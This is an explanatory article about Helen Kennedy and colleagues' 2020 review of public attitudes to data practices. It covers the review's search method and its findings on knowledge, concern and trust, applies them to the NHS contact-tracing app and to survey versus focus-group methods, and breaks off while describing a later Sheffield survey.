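# The 2020 review of public understanding and perceptions of data practices by Helen Kennedy and colleagues

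## What is the review, and how was it carried out?

*Public understanding and perceptions of data practices* is a review of research into what people know, think and feel about the collection and use of data about them. Helen Kennedy, Susan Oman, Mark Taylor, Jo Bates and Robin Steedman published it in May 2020. They read around 100 studies from the previous five years in which researchers had questioned the public, and looked for what the answers had in common. They did not question the public themselves for the review.

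The review was the first part of Living With Data, a larger project that Kennedy led at the University of Sheffield, where she is Professor of Digital Society. The rest of the project was new research that used a survey, interviews and focus groups to study what people think of particular uses of data and what would make those uses fair. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that pays for social research, funded the whole project. The foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2019* (2020) lists the grant at £286,543 over 28 months.

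### Why public views of data had become a policy concern

By 2020 Britain had two young organisations whose work depended on knowing what the public thought about data. The government had created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which aimed to make data "a force for good". The Nuffield Foundation, which funded the review, had set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and others, to ensure that data and AI work "for people and society". The institute was therefore one of the review's most likely users. The review's summary includes the usual note that its views are the authors' own.

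The University of Sheffield's *Living with data*, the notice announcing the project, said that existing polls took one issue at a time and produced "only snapshots of attitudes", and that understanding of the subject lacked a robust evidence base. That was a little strong, given that the project's own search later found hundreds of references. Studies were plentiful by 2020, but a civil servant lacked a way of telling whether a regulator's poll agreed with a sociologist's interviews.

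Nuffield made the grant in 2019, before the pandemic, and the review came out during it. In *Will the public trust the Covid-19 contact tracing app?*, an article of 21 May, Kennedy (2020) wrote that she had published the review that week, and applied it to the app that the National Health Service (NHS) was testing on the Isle of Wight. The app used Bluetooth to keep an anonymous log of other users who came close, and a user who developed symptoms could send them an alert. Ministers were relying on millions of people to download it. An earlier NHS project, the proposed care.data database, was a bad precedent. It had failed, and the usual account is that this was partly because nobody had made the opt-out clear.

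### What counts as a data practice

Kennedy and colleagues define data practices as "the systematic collection, analysis and sharing of data", together with the outcomes of these processes. An example from later in the same project is Confirm Your Identity, an online process run by the Department for Work and Pensions. It checks the identity of people claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare payment for people who are out of work or on low pay. The Living With Data team classed it as data matching, in which an organisation compares data in one dataset with data in another. The claimant supplies some personal details, which is collection. The department compares them with existing records, which is analysis, and also sharing if the records belong to someone else. The outcome, which matters most to the claimant, is whether the check succeeds or fails.

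Because the definition includes outcomes, the review covers a much wider range of research, including how people feel about a computer's decision on their benefit claim or criminal sentence as well as how they feel about handing over the information. It also covers what the authors call related phenomena, such as AI and facial recognition. The studies predate ChatGPT, so AI here mostly means systems that institutions use on people, such as automated decisions in criminal justice, and rarely the chatbots that people now use themselves.

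"Data practices" is an academic term. In *Living With Data research*, Kennedy, Oman and colleagues (2022) explain that they switched to "data uses" when talking to members of the public because it was shorter and more accessible.

Much of the data in question is personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governed in 2020. The European Union adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. It covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name on a form or a browsing history traceable to one individual. An organisation needs a lawful reason to use such information. People have the right to see what an organisation holds on them, to correct it and, in some circumstances, to have it deleted.

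Britain left the EU in January 2020 but applied EU law until the end of that year, so Kennedy and colleagues described GDPR as "still in force in the UK" when they wrote. They mentioned it because GDPR already provided for some of the changes that researchers were proposing in the studies under review. They left it to future research to find out whether people thought the existing rules were fair and wanted them enforced, or wanted different rules.

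### The search, step by step

The team published a full report, which includes a list of the literature, and a four-page summary. The summary has one paragraph on method.

Kennedy and colleagues began with a systematic search of online academic databases. In such a search, reviewers normally settle their search terms and their rules for what to include before they see any results, then run the terms through each database and check the results against the rules. This is meant to stop reviewers from simply collecting the papers they already know and like. The summary doesn't list the databases or the terms, so nobody could repeat the search from that document alone.

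They added a manual search, which started from literature they knew and "snowballed out". This usually means checking the works that a familiar paper cites and the later works that cite it, then doing the same with each useful find. It is slow, but it finds work that a database search would miss, such as the many reports by charities and regulators that never enter an academic database. Researchers on this subject also use terms loosely, so any fixed list of keywords will miss some relevant work. Taylor, Kennedy and Oman (2023), in *Challenging assumptions about the relationship between awareness of and attitudes to data*, point out that researchers often treat "awareness", "knowledge" and "understanding" as the same thing, and do likewise with "attitudes", "opinions" and "perceptions".

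The results of a snowball search depend heavily on which publications it starts from. Members of the team were active researchers in the field, and two of them co-wrote *Public perceptions of good data management* (Hartman, Kennedy and Steedman, 2020), a British survey on how people would like organisations to manage data. If such a team starts from publications it already has, it will tend to find the work that its own circle cites. The database search partly offsets this.

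Both searches covered many academic disciplines, and the review also includes grey literature, which is research published outside academic journals and books. This covers work by charities, governments, companies and independent bodies, as well as work that academics write for non-academic readers. Examples include the think tank Doteveryone's surveys of British attitudes to technology and the yearly tracker commissioned by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Leaving out such reports would exclude much of the polling that British officials read. However, few of them are peer reviewed, and an organisation that commissions a poll may have an interest in the result.

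Kennedy and colleagues then limited the review to original empirical research, meaning studies that gathered evidence from people, from the previous five years (roughly 2015 to 2020). According to the University of Sheffield, this reduced hundreds of references to around 100 studies. The academic work could come from any country, but the grey literature had to be about the UK.

Kennedy and colleagues chose to leave out research on children's understanding of data practices, which they considered a specialist area beyond their remit. They also left out research that focused on health because, they said, good syntheses of it already existed. The second reason has some merit, since researchers had, for instance, already reviewed what people in Britain and Ireland think about the use of patient records in medical research.

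### What these choices allow and prevent

A review like this one does not tell readers what percentage of people worry about their data. Reviewers produce a combined figure through meta-analysis, which averages the results of studies that measured the same thing in the same way and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Research on data practices seldom meets that condition.

Two British surveys on regulation show why it is difficult to average results across studies. Both appear in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Who cares what the public think?* (2022), a later evidence review for policy-makers. Doteveryone found in 2020 that 58% of people thought the technology sector was regulated too little. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in results from 2022, found that 30% of people disagreed that the digital sector is "regulated enough to protect my interests", while 31% agreed. An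 average of the 58% and the 30% would be meaningless because the surveys asked different questions. Interviews and focus groups, which make up a good part of the literature, give no percentages to average.

Kennedy and colleagues synthesised the studies in words, grouping what they read into ten findings. From these they drew three broad conclusions: that data matters are human matters, that context matters, and that inequalities matter. Quantities in this kind of text need careful reading. When Kennedy and colleagues write that "most research finds dissatisfaction" with how organisations use data now, they are counting studies. The statement could be true whether nine in ten people were dissatisfied or closer to half. It also doesn't distinguish a poll of 2,000 adults from a focus group of a dozen.

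This method is good at identifying recurring patterns. If the same worry turns up in a regulator's poll, a sociologist's interviews and a computer scientist's study of how people use an app, it is hard to attribute it to one badly worded question. Researchers might still share habits that bias their results in the same direction, and Kennedy and colleagues warn that how a study is done affects what it finds.

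The breadth of the question also leaves less room for detail on any one case. The Sheffield team covered perceptions, attitudes and feelings about data practices of nearly every sort, which lets them compare, say, trust in the police with trust in social media companies. ESRC's *Public support for accessing and linking data about people from various sources* (2022) reviews a much narrower question, the conditions under which the public supports linking data about people from different sources. An official designing a data-linking scheme can learn a good deal from the answer.

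Mixing countries and years makes the findings harder to interpret. The review's academic half was open to work from the United States, Australia, Ireland and Sweden as well as Britain, all of which Taylor and colleagues cite in their later survey of the same field. Americans have no general federal law like GDPR, so an American and a Briton who both feel they have no control over their data may well feel that way for different reasons. The five-year window also includes the date GDPR took effect, so some participants were describing life under the older rules. Readers who want only British evidence can turn to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which covered nearly 40 recent UK studies, including some on health data. However, the Institute called its selection a curated overview and described the Sheffield review as "comprehensive".

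Although the team excluded studies focused on health, the review still includes some findings about it, because general surveys often ask people to compare sectors. Kennedy reports from these surveys that people tend to trust healthcare institutions most with their data, central government less and commercial technology companies least. The review is therefore useful for comparing trust in the NHS with trust in other institutions. It is a poor guide to what people think about a specific use of medical records, such as a hospital passing them to a drug company, because the team excluded the studies that concentrate on such cases.

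This makes the contact-tracing app an awkward first test. The NHS, the government and private technology firms were all involved, so evidence on how far people trust each of them was relevant. But it was also a health app, and research on attitudes to health data would have been the closest thing to a precedent. Kennedy wrote that nobody yet knew whether the pandemic was changing attitudes to data gathering, and that more research was needed to find out what would make such an app trustworthy to the British public.

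## What did it find about knowledge, concern and trust?

Kennedy and colleagues describe people's knowledge of data practices as mixed, meaning that some people understand some practices. They name no individual studies in their summary, but surveys from the same period provide figures on how much people knew.

### What people know

*People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Coldicutt and Kitcher, 2018) reports a survey of 2,038 internet users that the think tank Doteveryone ran in December 2017. According to Taylor and colleagues, about 70% knew that companies record what they buy online, and nearly as many knew that companies record their searches and the websites they visit. Only 38% knew that companies collect data about their internet connection, and only 17% knew that companies collect what other people share about them.

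People mostly knew about data they produced by doing something, such as buying a pair of shoes, but most didn't know about data that companies received without them doing anything. They also knew more about how data is collected than about how it is used. Only 21% knew that companies may collect data to decide what price to charge them, and 70% didn't know that free apps make money from data. Everyone who answered these questions was online, so awareness among all adults would probably be lower.

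Surveys seem to disagree about how well people in the UK understand their data rights, and Taylor and colleagues call the results conflicting. For the survey in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Information Rights Strategic Plan* (2019), pollsters questioned 2,259 British adults and found that understanding was relatively low. For the European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019), Kantar questioned 27,524 people across the EU and found that understanding in the UK was relatively high compared with other European countries.

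| Right | UK adults who thought they had it | People across the EU who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| To see the data an organisation holds on you | 59% | 65% |
| To correct it | 49% | 61% |
| To have it deleted | 43% | 57% |
| To refuse, or have a say in, automated decisions | 31% | 41% |
| To move it to another provider | 30% | 50% |

The British and European findings conflict less than they seem to. The British pollsters asked people which rights they thought they had in law, while Kantar asked whether they had heard of each one, which is easier to say yes to. Knowledge in Britain could also be low in absolute terms and still high by European standards. The choice of adjective adds to the apparent conflict, since the European Commission's press release *Data Protection Regulation one year on* (2019) described Europeans as "relatively well aware" of their rights based on figures only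 somewhat higher than the British ones. In both surveys, people knew most about the right to see their own data and least about the rights to move it and those concerning automated decisions. The University of Sheffield adds in its account of the review that methods for finding out what people know "are not well developed".

### Concern, and what goes with it

Kennedy and colleagues are much firmer about concern, having found extensive evidence of it across all the literature. Kennedy explains that people's worries depend on who holds the data. They doubt whether even well-intentioned public bodies can keep data secure, and they worry that private companies will sell or share data without people's knowledge or consent.

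Concern can be widespread without being intense. In Kantar's survey for the European Commission, 62% of people who felt they lacked full control over the information they gave online were concerned about it, but only 16% were very concerned. The 62% was five points lower than in 2015. The ICO got very different figures from two questions in the same survey. When people were given a list of three bad outcomes, 54% said they were concerned about organisations using their data to make automated decisions about them. Only 6% put AI and automated decisions first when they had to rank nine data protection concerns.

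Kennedy and colleagues also say that concern is "not the whole picture", because people often see benefits and harms at the same time. For example, Miller and colleagues found that 74% of people valued the access to products and services the internet gave them, while 69% worried that it made life easier for scammers. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% held both views. People feel they have a say over their data in some settings, especially when they can easily access it, as with the health data they record about themselves.

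Kennedy and colleagues also argue that feelings and reasoning inform each other, so an official shouldn't assume that someone who fears a system has failed to think about it. Two of them had already studied this in focus groups on the BBC, which in 2018 began requiring people to sign in to its main online services. For *Complex ecologies of trust in data practices and data-driven systems*, Steedman, Kennedy and Jones (2020) spoke to 68 people in two northern English cities. Many participants knew of real data breaches at other companies, which had left them with a general anxiety they struggled to put into words. One woman over 75 said that an "evil element" would always find a way in, but had no clear idea what it might be. Some feelings had nothing to do with data practices. One woman distrusted the BBC with her data because of a bad news story about one of its presenters.

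### Acceptance, apathy or resignation?

Perhaps many people go on using the services despite their concerns because they don't mind very much. Researchers studying digital data in schools considered this possibility in Data Smart Schools' *Resignation, realism or normalisation?* (2019), and admitted that it would threaten the whole point of their project.

Kennedy and colleagues prefer to start from the fact that people feel unable to control what happens to their data, even if they want to. Some researchers call this digital resignation. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow argue that it is a rational response to surveillance and that routine company practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. The dispute matters to regulators because, if people are resigned, widespread use of a service is not evidence that they agree to its terms.

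To tell the explanations apart, researchers can ask people what they want and why they don't act. Someone who accepts data collection doesn't much want more control, someone who is apathetic doesn't care either way, and someone who is resigned wants control but thinks it pointless to try. Miller and colleagues asked some of these questions. They found that 91% of people thought it important to be able to choose how much data they share, which is hard to reconcile with general apathy, although it is easy to tell a pollster that something is important. They also found that 42% wanted to do more with their privacy settings but didn't know how, and that 25% saw no point because companies would get round them anyway. The 25% is the closest these surveys come to measuring resignation. The 42% looks more like a practical problem that better design could fix.

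Kantar's results for the European Commission are less favourable to the idea. Kantar found that 56% of social network users had tried to change their default privacy settings. Among those who hadn't, 29% said they trusted the site to choose suitable settings and 20% said they weren't worried about sharing their data. Only 30% of people who gave personal information online felt they had no control over it at all. However, Kantar asked only about information people knowingly provided, which leaves out the data they know least about.

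People's behaviour would be better evidence than their answers. Researchers could offer people an effective way to refuse data collection and see how many used it, but it would have to be very easy to use. Steedman and colleagues asked their groups about a personal data store, a system that lets users keep their own data and decide who may have it. Participants generally preferred this to current arrangements, but one woman who called it "a great idea" said she would never use it because it would take time. Anyone who looked only at her behaviour would wrongly conclude that she was happy with things as they were. Two younger participants said data gathering had become so normal that they had grown complacent. Steedman and colleagues suggest this could be a form of resignation, though it sounds at least as much like apathy.

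Kennedy and her co-authors are therefore right that using a service doesn't prove acceptance. On these figures, though, a sizeable minority of users are probably resigned, not most.

### Whom people trust, and with what

Trust varies widely between sectors. In the ICO survey, 66% of people had high trust in the NHS or their GP to store and use their personal information. The figure was 60% for the police, 55% for national government bodies, 34% for online retailers and 15% for social messaging platforms. The Open Data Institute also found healthcare ahead in 2018, at 64%, but it put online retailers at only 10%, so the order of the sectors is more reliable than the percentages.

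People may trust an institution and still doubt that their data will be safe with it. One man in the BBC groups run by Steedman and colleagues thought the broadcaster's privacy promise was sincere, but said he believed in the "cock-up theory" and expected data to leak by accident. Others trusted the BBC's intentions but thought nothing online was safe. Even if the BBC handled data perfectly, it would presumably still face some of this distrust.

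Kennedy and colleagues give the police as their main example of contradictory findings. People trust the police with their data, but they don't trust automated, data-driven decisions in criminal justice. These findings may be less contradictory than they look, because keeping a record of someone's address differs from using a computer to predict whether that person will reoffend. It is reasonable to trust an organisation with the first and not the second. A police force would be wrong to take the 60% as support for automated decisions.

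Kennedy and her co-authors add that distrust is sometimes appropriate, because organisations have to earn trust. Steedman and colleagues give the examples of Facebook's handling of user data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal and reports of racism in the algorithms that American courts and police use. They quote the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that "trust-busting can be a morally proper goal". Kennedy cites Baier for the stronger claim that distrust is "often" morally proper.

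The argument poses a problem for the ICO's first strategic goal at the time, which was to increase the public's trust and confidence in how organisations use data. If some of the public's distrust is justified, a rise in trust is desirable only if organisations have come to deserve it.

### What people want changed, and who should change it

According to Kennedy and colleagues, people want organisations to be honest about data and to have a real dialogue with the public. They also want enforced regulation, a right to redress when things go wrong, and more personal control.

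Personal control and legal protection are hard to separate. When the ICO asked what would increase people's trust, 71% put a ban on sharing data without permission among their top three choices, and 61% chose fines for using it without permission. Only 42% chose making it easier to see and change the consent they had given. A ban on sharing without permission gives people control that the law enforces for them. The BBC groups show why people might prefer this. Participants thought managing their own data store would be a lot of work, and many doubted it would be secure. One man asked Steedman and colleagues what would stop a company from secretly copying his data out of the store, and said the store wouldn't help him without legal protection.

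Researchers disagree about who should act. Those who study how systems work tend to want technology companies to act, and recommend clearer communication and "privacy by design" (building privacy protections into a system from the start). Critical scholars, who focus more on power and inequality, tend to want governments to act, through policies to protect marginalised groups, better enforcement, public consultation and education. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher's discipline influences these proposals, which makes them a weaker guide to public opinion than the findings on concern. In the ICO survey, 83% of people said they would hold the company responsible if it lost their data, and 11% the government. But someone can blame a company for a breach and still want the government to make stricter rules.

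Kennedy and colleagues advise policy-makers to look beyond headline findings, to communicate in terms that lay people can follow, and to connect data policy with work on equality and open government. They also warn against concentrating on what citizens should do to protect themselves when the state and industry could improve data practices. They advise practitioners to be honest about what they do with data, to listen to marginalised groups, and to learn what harm data-driven decisions can cause. Most of this advice is hard to disagree with, but it is less useful to an official facing a trade-off, such as when a system would work better if it collected more data.

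### The contact-tracing app

Kennedy wanted the NHS app to remain optional, so that people would feel some control over their data. She also wanted Britain to copy Iceland, where observers credited the success of the national app to clear rules about data use, temporary storage and a plan to withdraw the app after the pandemic. She expected people to be confused about whether to trust the NHS app, because they trust the organisations behind it to different degrees. She pointed out that older and poorer people, who were among those most at risk from the virus, were also less likely to have the devices and skills to use the app.

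Other research from those weeks supports Kennedy on time limits. In the RSA's *track trace and trust* (2020), people were more supportive of an app that kept data for only 28 days and would go out of use once the virus subsided. But a centralised system run by the NHS didn't bother them much, even though it offered less privacy. The RSA attributed this to trust in the NHS. People may have been less confused than she expected.

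In an Ipsos MORI poll of 20–22 May, reported in Privacy International's *UK public lack trust in government to protect data and curb virus*, about three-quarters of people were confident that they could use the app and willing to follow its recommendations, but only 40% were confident that the government would protect their data. So at least a third must have been willing to follow the app's recommendations without that confidence in the government. This fits the review's point that people can use a system without accepting its data practices. If people did what they told the pollsters they would, it also suggests that the government needed trust less than Kennedy implied.

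Besides worrying about privacy, people doubted that the app would work. In the same poll, only 42% were confident that it could help limit the spread of the virus. Like Kennedy, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020) recommends clear limits on data use and attention to vulnerable groups, but its first recommendations are a transparent evidence base and an independent review of the technology. The government withdrew the app after the Isle of Wight trial and the NHS launched a new one in September 2020, so the advice was never tested nationally on the app that Kennedy was writing about.

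### The three conclusions

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that data matters are human matters, meaning that those who govern data should start from the experiences of the people it affects. This is more a value judgement than a finding, because evidence can show that people dislike a system but not how much their dislike should count against the system's benefits.

The best-supported conclusion is that people's attitudes depend on context, including who gathers the data, what data it is, whose it is, what it is used for and what effects that use has. This makes it hard for officials to predict from public approval of one use whether people will approve of another.

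Kennedy and her co-authors also conclude that social inequalities influence what people know and feel about data practices, and how much they trust them. The evidence on trust is less consistent than this suggests, since Steedman and colleagues found no clear pattern by age, disability or poverty in how much people trusted the BBC with their data.

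## Why does it warn against relying on surveys of "the public"?

If people's attitudes depend on context and on their place in society, a single figure for what "the public" thinks can easily mislead. Kennedy and colleagues therefore warn against headline findings, which are summary figures or claims that people repeat without the method or context. Some researchers write of "publics" to make the point that there is no single public with one view.

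In the review's summary, Kennedy and her co-authors say that research is "beginning to pay attention to differences" between people, and that researchers' methods always affect what they find, not just when they use surveys. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2020) are more critical in *Approaching public perceptions of datafication through the lens of inequality*, where they write that research on public perceptions "rarely engages" with inequality. But they don't claim that every pollster treats people as alike, and they cite a Doteveryone survey which found that wealthier people saw more benefit in digital technology than others did, by 57% to 43%.

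Surveys call for caution because of their averages, their question wording and what they can't pick up. These reasons are separate, and some are stronger than others.

### How support changes with context

British support for facial recognition varied widely by use in a YouGov survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019). Police use in criminal investigations had 70% support, unlocking phones 54% and use in airports 50%. Only 7% of people supported supermarkets using it to track shoppers' behaviour, 6% supported schools using it to monitor pupils' expressions, and 4% supported employers using it to decide whom to hire.

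This is a good reason not to ask people whether they support facial recognition in general, but it is not a reason to distrust surveys, since a survey revealed the differences. A single figure can mislead when quoted alone. A later government report, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, cites the 70% as a sign of "high levels of public support" for police use. The figure is correct, but the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that people's support assumed appropriate safeguards. In the same survey, 55% agreed that the government should limit police use to specific circumstances, and the Institute led with this majority when it announced the results. The two findings are compatible, because someone can want the police to identify a murderer from CCTV footage without wanting them to scan everyone at a football match.

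Support also varies between police uses of facial recognition. The ICO's *Biometrics Report*, a later survey, found that 63% of people were comfortable with the police using the technology, but the figure was 78% for finding missing people and 77% for identifying suspects after an incident. The ICO advises caution in comparing its results with those from 2019 because the methods differed, so the difference between 70% and 63% is not good evidence that support fell.

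### Who the averages leave out

An average can also hide differences between people. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones had found no clear pattern in how much people in the BBC focus groups trusted the broadcaster. They then looked for differences in what these people understood and how they felt.

The participants met in 11 groups, including one at a technology centre for unemployed people, one at an arts centre for people with learning disabilities and one at a women's craft group. The researchers first asked what people knew about why the BBC made users sign in. They then explained some of what the BBC did with the data, such as recommending programmes and monitoring social media for comments about itself, and asked how people felt about these uses.

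Most participants under 35 understood the explanation and had few objections. Their main complaint was having to sign in too often. Most of those aged 65 or over found the explanation hard to follow, and only 11 of the 19 used services such as iPlayer or YouTube every week, compared with 27 of the 28 younger people. Many of the older participants still had strong feelings about data. One woman over 75 stayed off social media because she was "afraid of it".

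Young people with mild learning disabilities had much in common with the older participants. Nearly all used personalised services, but they didn't know why the BBC wanted their postcode, and one man feared that someone could use it to track where he was. A pollster who reported only that young people were relaxed about data would miss this group.

Poverty seemed to affect whether people spoke. One man came to the technology centre because he had no regular access to a computer elsewhere. He joined in while his group talked about the media in general, then withdrew when the conversation turned to data. Another participant there answered questions about data by talking about being poor. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people like these were ashamed of being excluded.

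That may be right, but silence is weak evidence for it. The same researchers criticise an earlier study of a check-in app, by Humphreys, for concluding that users had no strong feelings about data gathering because they hadn't mentioned it. Someone who has never used a service may also have little to say about it. The sample was limited too. Of the 68 participants, 48 were white British, and Kennedy and her co-authors accept that a more ethnically diverse group might have led them to different conclusions. They didn't find that race or gender affected people's perceptions, but they don't conclude that these are irrelevant. The groups give pollsters good reason to look for differences by age, disability and poverty, but can't show how large those differences are.

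Most online surveys would never reach the man at the technology centre. When Hartman and colleagues surveyed people about data management in 2019, 98.9% of their respondents used the internet every day. The Ada Lovelace Institute says even some of the surveys it considers robust include few people from marginalised groups, such as those who are digitally excluded. Pollsters can adjust their results if a sample has too few older people, but they can't recover the views of people who never go online.

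### How wording affects answers

Kennedy and her co-authors point out in the full review that the wording of a question, the framing of an issue, the presence of an interviewer and the other people in a focus group can all affect what someone says. *Researching public trust in datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) repeats this point, along with the complaint that researchers in this field seldom acknowledge the problem.

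Taylor and colleagues at Sheffield ran into a wording problem when they reused some of Doteveryone's questions in their own survey. Doteveryone had asked whether "organizations" collected data about people in various ways. The Sheffield team worried that people might take this to mean all or most organisations, so they asked about "any organizations" instead.

| Way of collecting data | Doteveryone: "organizations" | Sheffield: "any organizations" |
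|---|---|---|
| Tracking what people do online | 85% | 91% |
| From smart devices | 60% | 77% |
| Data that people have shared collectively | 57% | 83% |

Taylor and his co-authors say the extra word may account for the higher figures. It probably accounts for some of the difference, since it is easier to believe that one organisation does something than that most do. But Doteveryone published its results in 2018 and the Sheffield team ran its survey in autumn 2020, so its respondents had had longer to hear about data collection. The samples also differed, partly because the Sheffield team recruited extra people from several minority groups. To isolate the effect of the word, researchers would have to put each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

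Adding "any" also made it harder to write false statements, which a knowledge test needs so that people can't score well by answering "true" to everything. Doteveryone had treated it as false that organisations track people's eye movements to see what they look at online. Some of the Sheffield team doubted this, because companies had tried eye-tracking and a single trial by any organisation might make the statement true. Taylor and colleagues kept Doteveryone's answer despite these doubts, so the 48% of people who said "true" were marked wrong. Even the people who did best on the other questions generally answered "true" to this one, perhaps because they knew about such trials.

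A lack of information about data practices is a more serious problem than a badly chosen word. Researchers can only tell whether people's answers are correct if they know what organisations do with data, and organisations often don't tell them.

### What a questionnaire can miss

Kennedy and colleagues ask researchers to recognise that some things are "not easily captured by quantitative methods", including contradictory views, emotions, everyday experiences of data, and the ways people negotiate or resist data practices.

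One woman in the BBC groups stopped using iPlayer when the BBC made her sign in, because she believed a public broadcaster shouldn't collect data without informed consent. She kept her Netflix subscription. She might look inconsistent on a questionnaire, but she held the BBC to a higher standard. Another woman strongly disliked personalised recommendations but thought people who couldn't easily leave the house would appreciate them. A man with a mild learning disability turned off YouTube's autoplay because he liked to choose for himself, a small act of resistance that few pollsters would think to ask about.

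Contradictory answers are especially hard to interpret. In the Sheffield survey, 17% of people agreed with nearly every statement about data, even when the statements were hard to reconcile. Some agreed both that they had no strong opinions about data collection and that they were concerned about the role of companies in public services. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these people might have been resigned to data collection, confused by the statements, or ticking the same box each time to finish quickly. A policy-maker would want to know which explanation is right. The survey answers alone don't show this, but an interviewer could ask.

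Still, "not easily" is about the right strength for this argument. Pollsters can ask about feelings, and can ask about benefits and harms in the same survey, as Doteveryone did. But they have to know what to ask, which is a good reason to interview people before writing the questionnaire.

### What surveys do well

An official who read about the woman who gave up iPlayer would want to know how many other people felt the same way. Interviews and focus groups can't show that, but a survey can give an estimate.

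Hartman and colleagues surveyed 2,169 people in the UK in May 2019 about eight ways of managing personal data. They measured preferences in three ways so that the results wouldn't depend on one type of question. Each person rated four of the eight approaches, picked at random, from 0 to 10, and then made a series of choices between two approaches. People also took part in a conjoint experiment, in which they chose between invented scenarios that randomly varied the type of data, who controlled it, what people could do about it and what it was for. Varying these features at random lets researchers work out how much each one affects people's choices.

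A personal data store got an average rating of 7.7, a new public regulator 7.6 and a card for opting out of data collection 7.5. Four less familiar approaches, including a data co-operative run by its members, scored between 5.9 and 6.4. The current arrangement, in which people accept a company's terms and the company controls the data, came last with 4.9. In the side-by-side choices, people were at least 30 percentage points more likely to pick any of the top three than the current arrangement. In the scenarios, people were about 30 points more likely to choose one that gave control to the individual instead of a company, and about 15 points more likely to choose one that used the data to benefit society instead of to make a profit.

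Hartman and colleagues also found few differences between groups of people. Those under 35 rated the current arrangement about one point higher than older people, and people who knew less about data rated it about half a point higher than those who knew more. Gender, ethnicity, education, employment and household income made no clear difference.

This counts against the view that social inequality plays a major role in what people think about data, but it doesn't refute it, because the survey covered only data management and left out almost everyone who was offline. About 200 respondents were from ethnic minorities, and each person rated only half the approaches, so only about 100 of them would have rated any one approach. The survey could easily have missed a small difference. But it would probably have picked up a strong disagreement between rich and poor internet users about who should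 control their data.

The ratings also have a wording problem. Hartman and colleagues described the personal data store as "secure" and told people that its purpose was to give them control, but described the current arrangement as one in which people couldn't negotiate the terms or see how the company used their data. They didn't mention the work of running a data store, which had put off some people in the BBC groups. Some of the gap between 7.7 and 4.9 must come from these descriptions.

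### The limits of focus groups and juries

In the summer of 2019 Kennedy, Steedman and Jones put similar options to a citizen jury, a small group of people who hear from experts, discuss a question and make a recommendation. Twelve people met for a day, heard the arguments for and against five approaches to managing data, and ranked the approaches. Opting out came first and the personal data store second, which is close to the survey result. But the current arrangement came third, ahead of handing responsibility to an independent body and managing data collectively.

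Kennedy and colleagues think the current arrangement did better because the jurors had discussed how hard introducing anything new would be. If so, the survey overstated how much people would want change once they had thought about the practicalities. However, a jury of 12 is weak evidence for this, and it ranked five options instead of eight.

The researchers also influenced the discussion. To save money, two of them acted as the expert witnesses, and the third ran the sessions and helped put the jurors' suggestions into words. Kennedy presented five benefits and five risks of data-driven systems, ending with the risk that people defer to computers because computers seem objective. Most of the questions that followed were about this risk. The jurors then added six new criteria for a trustworthy system, four directly related to this risk. None of the six made the jurors' top five that morning,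 but by the end of the day the need for "human fail-safes" was one of their five final recommendations.

Kennedy and her co-authors say earlier studies had not found that people wanted this, perhaps because researchers had never offered it as an option. That would be a point in favour of juries. But the jurors might never have recommended it if Kennedy had ended with a different risk.

She and her colleagues shared the slides and notes from the talks, and they argue that other experts or facilitators would have influenced the jury differently. They are right, so replacing surveys with discussions wouldn't solve the problem. Another team can change one word in a survey question and ask it again, but it is much harder to rerun a conversation.

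### The advice to researchers

Kennedy and colleagues advise researchers to describe their context, methods and framing in detail, explain how these affected their findings, and "avoid categorical claims" based on headline findings. They want more research on how inequality influences what people know and feel about data, and on what people would consider fair. They advise policy-makers to read across academic disciplines, policy areas and the work of charities, and to be wary of taking results at face value.

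It is hard to write about public opinion without reducing it to one broad claim, even for people who agree with this advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute quotes the advice near the start of its evidence review, then gives as its first finding that there is "consistent evidence of public support for more and better regulation". That finding does draw on many studies, and the Institute adds that researchers still need to find out what people mean by "better". Hartman and colleagues had less evidence when they concluded that current arrangements "require radical change in order to win public support", since they relied on a single online survey.

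Officials often have room for only one sentence about public opinion, but they can include more than one figure in it. A briefing on facial recognition could state that in 2019, assuming proper safeguards, 70% of people supported police use in criminal investigations, and 55% wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances.

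## Have later studies of data and AI supported it?

Three members of the review team soon followed its advice in Taylor and colleagues' autumn 2020 survey of 2,000 UK adults, which was designed to find out whether people who know more about data uses view those uses more or less favourably. Earlier researchers had usually studied only what people know or only how they feel.

### Does knowing more make people more positive?

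Many efforts to win public trust assume that people distrust data systems because they don't understand them, and will trust them once they have better information. Critics call this the deficit model, because it blames distrust on the public's lack of understanding. Taylor and colleagues see it behind transparency campaigns and projects that teach data skills. They cite the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who studied Black people's involvement in health projects and found that some understood perfectly well and still said no, which she calls "informed refusal".

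The survey company Qualtrics recruited a sample that matched UK adults on gender, age, income and disability. The team added extra respondents, called "boosts", from groups that would be too small to analyse in an ordinary sample: people born abroad, LGBTQ+ people, people from minority ethnic groups, and people claiming Universal Credit. The team dropped anyone who typed nonsense into the comment boxes or finished in under 450 seconds.

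Respondents first marked 19 statements about data as true or false, or said they didn't know. Most (56%) wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy won't share their data without permission. They then said how far they agreed with ten statements of opinion. While 83% wanted more control over how organisations use their data, 52% thought that collecting and analysing data could be good for society.

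The team compared the two sets of answers using latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their pattern of answers. Researchers choose the number of groups, and the software finds the groups that best explain which answers tend to go together. The team tried two to ten groups for each set of questions and settled on four.

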